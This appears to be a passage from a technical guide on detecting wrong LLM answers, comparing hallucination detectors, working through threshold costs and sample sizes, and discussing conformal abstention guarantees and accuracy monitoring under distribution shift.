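The numbers in the second question are rules of thumb drawn from published experiments. No study has tested them as limits.

Probing can still be possible when the answering model's weights are unavailable, because a probe can use another model's hidden states. *LLM Router* (2026) reports that hidden states from open-weight models were strong predictors of whether closed commercial models would answer correctly. In several cases they worked better than the answering model's own hidden states. Rathmayr and colleagues' best detector combines an observer probe with a second detector. It had an AUROC of 0.866 for detecting unsupported claims in pooled answers from two proprietary systems.

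### Accuracy, delay and computing cost

*OpenHalDet* compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets covering question answering, summaries, mathematics, code and other tasks. The table shows seven of the detectors. Each detector has an overall average AUROC for each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the AUROC column gives the range of those averages. The times come from a separate test on the smallest model, using four of the datasets.

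| Detector | What it needs | Average AUROC | Seconds per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states in words | One short extra output | 0.58–0.64 | 11 |
| Perplexity, based on the average log-probability per token | Token probabilities | 0.65–0.73 | 5 |
| True-or-false question to the model | One extra output and its probabilities | 0.67–0.72 | 174 |
| Agreement with sampled answers (SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore) | Five extra answers | 0.59–0.72 | 444 |
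| Semantic entropy | Five extra answers | 0.58–0.62 | 444 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's network | Hidden states and labels | 0.73–0.78 | 5 |
| MIND, another small network | Hidden states and labels | 0.74–0.76 | 84 |

For all four models, both trained networks had a higher average than any untrained score, but an untrained score was higher on some tasks. On mathematics with Qwen3-14B, a score based on the probabilities of sampled answers reached 0.83, against 0.79 for the better of the two networks. On code with Llama 3.2 3B, the true-or-false question reached 0.77, against 0.73.

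These averages are close to a best case for trained detectors, because *OpenHalDet* splits each dataset into training, validation and test questions. The detectors were therefore tested only on sources they had seen in training, and they also had plenty of labels. The timing test used at most 100 examples per dataset, about 60 of them for training. In that test, Azaria and Mitchell's network had an average AUROC of 0.58, and perplexity had 0.77. With full training data on the same four datasets and the same model, the network averaged 0.72 and perplexity 0.67. The timing test's figures are noisy because its test sets were small, but the gap is wide enough to be a good reason not to train a probe on 60 answers.

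The benchmark also makes weak scores look better than they are, because it uses the test labels to decide which direction of a score means "wrong", so no detector has an AUROC below 0.5. An operator without labels can't choose the direction this way. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six untrained detectors on 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and found that three of them rated correct answers as riskier than wrong ones. Operators therefore need a few dozen graded answers to check even an untrained score before relying on it.

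Sampling is by far the slowest option. Generating five extra answers added more than four seconds per question in the *OpenHalDet* test. A service could generate them in parallel to shorten the wait, but that would not reduce the computation. Running a trained probe takes about a millisecond once the hidden states are available, and *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used about 0.9 GPU-hours for a whole experiment with probes on seven models.

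### A threshold that fails to transfer

Let π be the share of the primary system's answers that are correct. If the verifier accepts a share r of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones, then

accuracy of accepted answers = rπ / [rπ + w(1 − π)].

Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Suppose also each abstention costs $2, because a person has to answer instead, and each wrong answer shown costs $20 to correct.

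| Questions | π | r | w | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted answers | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar source | 80% | 80% | 20% | 68% | 94% | $1,440 |
| Harder source, verifier unchanged | 40% | 80% | 20% | 44% | 73% | $3,520 |
| Harder source, verifier worse | 40% | 65% | 40% | 50% | 52% | $5,800 |

Having people answer everything would cost $2,000. The verifier saves $560 per 1,000 questions on the familiar source, but it loses money on the harder source, even in the second row, where it separates right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before.

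The same calculation in odds shows what a better threshold would have to do:

odds that an accepted answer is right = (r / w) × π / (1 − π).

This verifier multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by four, from 4:1 to 16:1 on the familiar source and from 2:3 to 8:3 on the harder one. Reaching 90% accuracy on the harder source requires odds of 9:1, so r/w, the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones, has to be 13.5. A verifier that accepted 80% of right answers could therefore accept only about 6% of wrong ones. A stricter threshold would reduce coverage but may reach the required ratio if the verifier separates right answers from wrong ones well enough among its highest scores.

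In the third row, accepted answers are still more accurate than the system's answers overall, 52% against 40%. That advantage disappears when w equals r. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) derives the same condition for systems that give up on some reasoning problems. It shows that if the rule rejects a larger share of the correct answers than of the incorrect ones, the error rate among the remaining answers rises.

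If the verifier's probabilities are well calibrated, the operator can calculate the threshold from the costs of a wrong answer and of abstaining. If a wrong answer costs $20 and abstaining costs $2, showing an answer with probability p of being right costs 20(1 − p) dollars on average, so the system should show it when p is above 0.9. If the probabilities are not well calibrated, the operator can try several thresholds on graded answers, keep the one with the lowest total cost, and confirm it on graded answers that weren't used to choose it.

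### How many graded answers a check needs

To estimate an accuracy of about p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, an operator needs roughly

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

graded answers. For 90% accuracy within 3 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384. A margin of 5 points needs 138.

The 384 answers have to be a random sample of those accepted. At 50% coverage, the operator has to run about 770 questions to get that many. Each source needs its own sample. The margin of error accounts only for random sampling, so grading mistakes add further error.

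A large drop in accuracy shows up much sooner. If accuracy has fallen from 94% to 73%, a sample of 50 accepted answers will typically give an estimated range of about 60% to 85%, which is enough reason to stop using the threshold.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

An operator who picks the threshold that looks best on a graded sample will tend to be too optimistic. Conformal methods and their relatives allow for this by building a safety margin into the choice. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a version for selective answering:

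1. Fix K candidate thresholds before looking at any labels.
2. Run the primary system on a calibration set of questions with known answers, then score and grade each answer.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted answers, n, and the errors among them, k.
4. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate that holds with probability 1 − δ/K.
5. Keep the threshold with the highest coverage whose bound is no higher than the target error rate, α. If there is none, report that the target can't be met.

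Dividing δ by K corrects for testing K thresholds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure either finds no threshold or finds one whose true error rate is at most α. The verifier's scores don't need to be calibrated, because the procedure uses only their order.

Dong and Shinnou compare two upper bounds on the error rate among accepted answers, given k errors in a sample of n. The Hoeffding bound is k/n + √[ln(1/γ) / (2n)], where γ is the allowed chance that the bound fails for a given threshold. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which a sample of n would contain k or fewer errors with probability exactly γ, and it is usually much tighter. With 384 accepted answers, a single threshold, a target error rate of 10% and γ = 0.05, the Clopper–Pearson bound allows up to 28 errors, whereas the Hoeffding bound allows 14.

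On a set of common-sense questions, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong 21% of the time. With a semantic entropy threshold chosen using the Clopper–Pearson bound and a 10% target error rate, it answered 77% of the test questions and was wrong on 9.2% of those, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. Vicuna-13B, which was wrong 35% of the time, answered 13% of the questions at the same target. For Vicuna-7B, which was wrong 41% of the time, 66 of the 100 splits produced no threshold. A better score than semantic entropy would have let the models answer more questions.

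However, the experiments skip the division by K. The published procedure tests every threshold at the full δ and keeps the most permissive one that passes, which gives unsafe thresholds more chances to pass by luck than the proof allows. In one case where only 14 of 100 splits yielded a threshold, the average test error was 5.5% against a target of 5%. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (2026) shows how much this kind of luck can matter in model routing. When the winner of an audit was deployed, the chosen router then failed in 29.6% of trials. A stricter rule cut this to 0.6% and still deployed a router in 86% of trials, compared with 92% under the original rule.

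Operators should also check which error rate a guarantee covers. Some methods bound the share of all questions that the system both answers and gets wrong. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong meets a 5% limit. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that accuracy among the answers given is more useful, since users can see whether the system has answered. Azizian and colleagues' cross-task experiment bounded the share of wrong answers that were accepted (w in the example), which stayed at 20% while accuracy fell from 94% to 73%.

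### When the guarantee lapses

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration answers and the new ones could be swapped without changing any probabilities. In practice, the questions have to come from the same source, and the primary system, its settings and the grader have to stay the same. A larger calibration set tightens the bound but doesn't correct for differences between the calibration questions and the new ones.

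A change in the mix of questions alone can invalidate a threshold's guarantee. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that a standard threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials after such a change. They propose setting a separate threshold for each group of questions, defined for instance by topic and difficulty, and dividing δ among the groups. On ARC, a set of school science questions, two of three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials with this method, but their coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Qwen3-4B abstained on every question.

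The method also requires enough labels in each group. Salem and colleagues leave out groups with fewer than 30 calibration answers. To certify an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence, an operator needs 29 accepted answers with no errors, or 44 per group if five groups share the allowed 5% chance of failure. The method offers no protection for a new source that fits none of the groups.

Changing the primary system can have a similar effect. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested sets of candidate answers that were meant to contain the correct answer 70% of the time. Sets for Qwen2.5-7B met this target when they were calibrated on that model, but fell up to 7.8 percentage points short when they were calibrated on another model.

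Error rates sometimes rise only slightly when a threshold is used in a new domain. *ConformalGuard* (2026) calibrated mail classifiers to flag at most 1% of legitimate messages in one collection, then tested them on another. Three of the five results stayed within the limit, and the worst was 2.1%. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one benchmark of long factual answers, and error rates on a second stayed broadly near their targets. The shift was mild because both benchmarks test factual writing. An operator would still have needed labels from the second benchmark to know that the thresholds had held.

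### Uses in routing, search and medicine

Most of the measured uses from 2025 and 2026 are experiments, and published results from live services are scarce. Model routing is the closest to everyday use, because routing depends on estimating whether a cheap model will be right before paying for an expensive one. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which uses probes on hidden states to route questions, found that the reliability of the probes' estimates, not the routing rule, limited the results.

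*TRACER* (2026) applies the idea to classification. It trains a small model on a large model's logged outputs, then uses the small model for the inputs it can handle. In an experiment with requests in 150 categories, a small model trained on Claude Sonnet 4.6's outputs took over all the traffic and needed less than a millisecond per request. It could also learn Sonnet's mistakes, because those outputs were its training labels.

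*TRACER* retrains the small model on requests that the small model is unsure about and passes on to the large one. If a verifier's labels were collected this way, most of the graded answers would be ones it had rejected, and the operator would learn little about the wrong answers it accepts. Some of the labels therefore have to come from a random sample of accepted answers.

In search, *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests thresholds that adjust as feedback arrives, using streams of 30,000 questions that switch between trivia and search queries from Natural Questions. The streams are simulated, and a live service would need a steady supply of feedback. In medicine, both Jafar and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues tested probes on existing question sets, and no patients or clinicians used the scores.

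### Monitoring without labels

Without labeling any answers, an operator can track coverage, the spread of the verifier's scores, answer length, the number of refusals, and how often a second model agrees with the answers. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to grade a sample. In the threshold example, coverage fell from 68% to 44% or 50%, which a dashboard would show within a few hundred questions.

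But coverage can also stay the same while accuracy falls sharply. If the primary system is right 40% of the time and the verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, coverage is 68%, the same as on the familiar source. The accuracy of the accepted answers is then 47%.

More elaborate methods estimate accuracy itself from unlabeled answers. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) trains a small classifier on the model's uncertainty at each token, then averages the classifier's predictions over a group of questions. The paper tests nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten science and mathematics benchmarks. When the classifier was trained on one easy and one hard benchmark, its accuracy estimates for the other eight were off by 3 to 15 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Training on a single benchmark gave typical errors of 20 to 27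 points. A simpler method, which sets a threshold on one uncertainty score and counts the answers that pass, was usually at least as accurate.

The group estimates could be accurate even when the classifier was close to chance on individual answers, because errors in both directions cancel in an average. Such a monitor can therefore work where a verifier fails, but it can't identify which answers to withhold. It also failed for five of the nine models tested on conversations with real users, where its estimates for 11 categories of request had no statistically significant correlation with a language-model judge's scores. For the other four models, the correlation was 0.79 to 0.91. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro advise retraining the monitor whenever the serving configuration changes.

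Estimates of this kind usually assume pure covariate shift, so a concept shift can make them wrong (*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, 2026). *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) states that estimates based only on a model's own outputs amplify its biases on new data, and proposes adding an outside model. This should help when the two models make different mistakes.

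### Monitoring with a few labels

A small, steady supply of graded answers removes the need for that assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine it with a larger number of answers graded by a model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error rate = (model-graded error rate on the large sample) + (true error rate − model-graded error rate, both on the small sample).

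Suppose a model marks 12% of 1,500 answers as wrong. On another 100 answers, it marks 10 as wrong, while people find 15 errors. The difference is 5 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 12% + 5%, or 17%. This correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the model grades poorly, but better grading makes the estimate more precise. The monitoring system raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since launch exceeds an upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance. The bounds hold at every step, so frequent checking doesn't push the probability of a false alarm above the chosen limit.

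In a question-answering test, each step supplied one answer with a true label and 15 without. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with step 530 when it used only the true labels. With GPT-4.1 as the grading model and a refinement that adjusts the weight given to its grades, the alarm came at step 450, still about 170 labels after the error rate passed the limit. The delay would be longer for a service with a long good record, because older results would keep the average error rate low. An operator concerned about sudden changes should therefore also check the error rate over a recent window.

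The operator of a verifier can apply the same method to accepted answers only. After an alarm, the next step is to grade a fresh sample of answers and compare the verifier's performance with that of an untrained score on that sample.

| What the new sample shows | Response |
|---|---|
| The ranking is as good as before, but the probabilities or the accuracy at the threshold have changed | Refit the calibration curve and choose a new threshold |
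| The ranking is worse, but still better than the best untrained score | Set a stricter threshold, and retrain once there are enough new labels |
| The ranking is no better than that of an untrained score | Switch to the untrained score |
| No score separates right answers from wrong ones | Pass these questions to people or to a stronger model |

Changing the primary system, its prompt or its tools calls for a new labeled sample, even if monitoring has raised no alarm. Switching to an untrained score still requires labeling, because its old threshold is as likely to be wrong on the new questions as the verifier's was. Checking that threshold also takes 384 labeled accepted answers.
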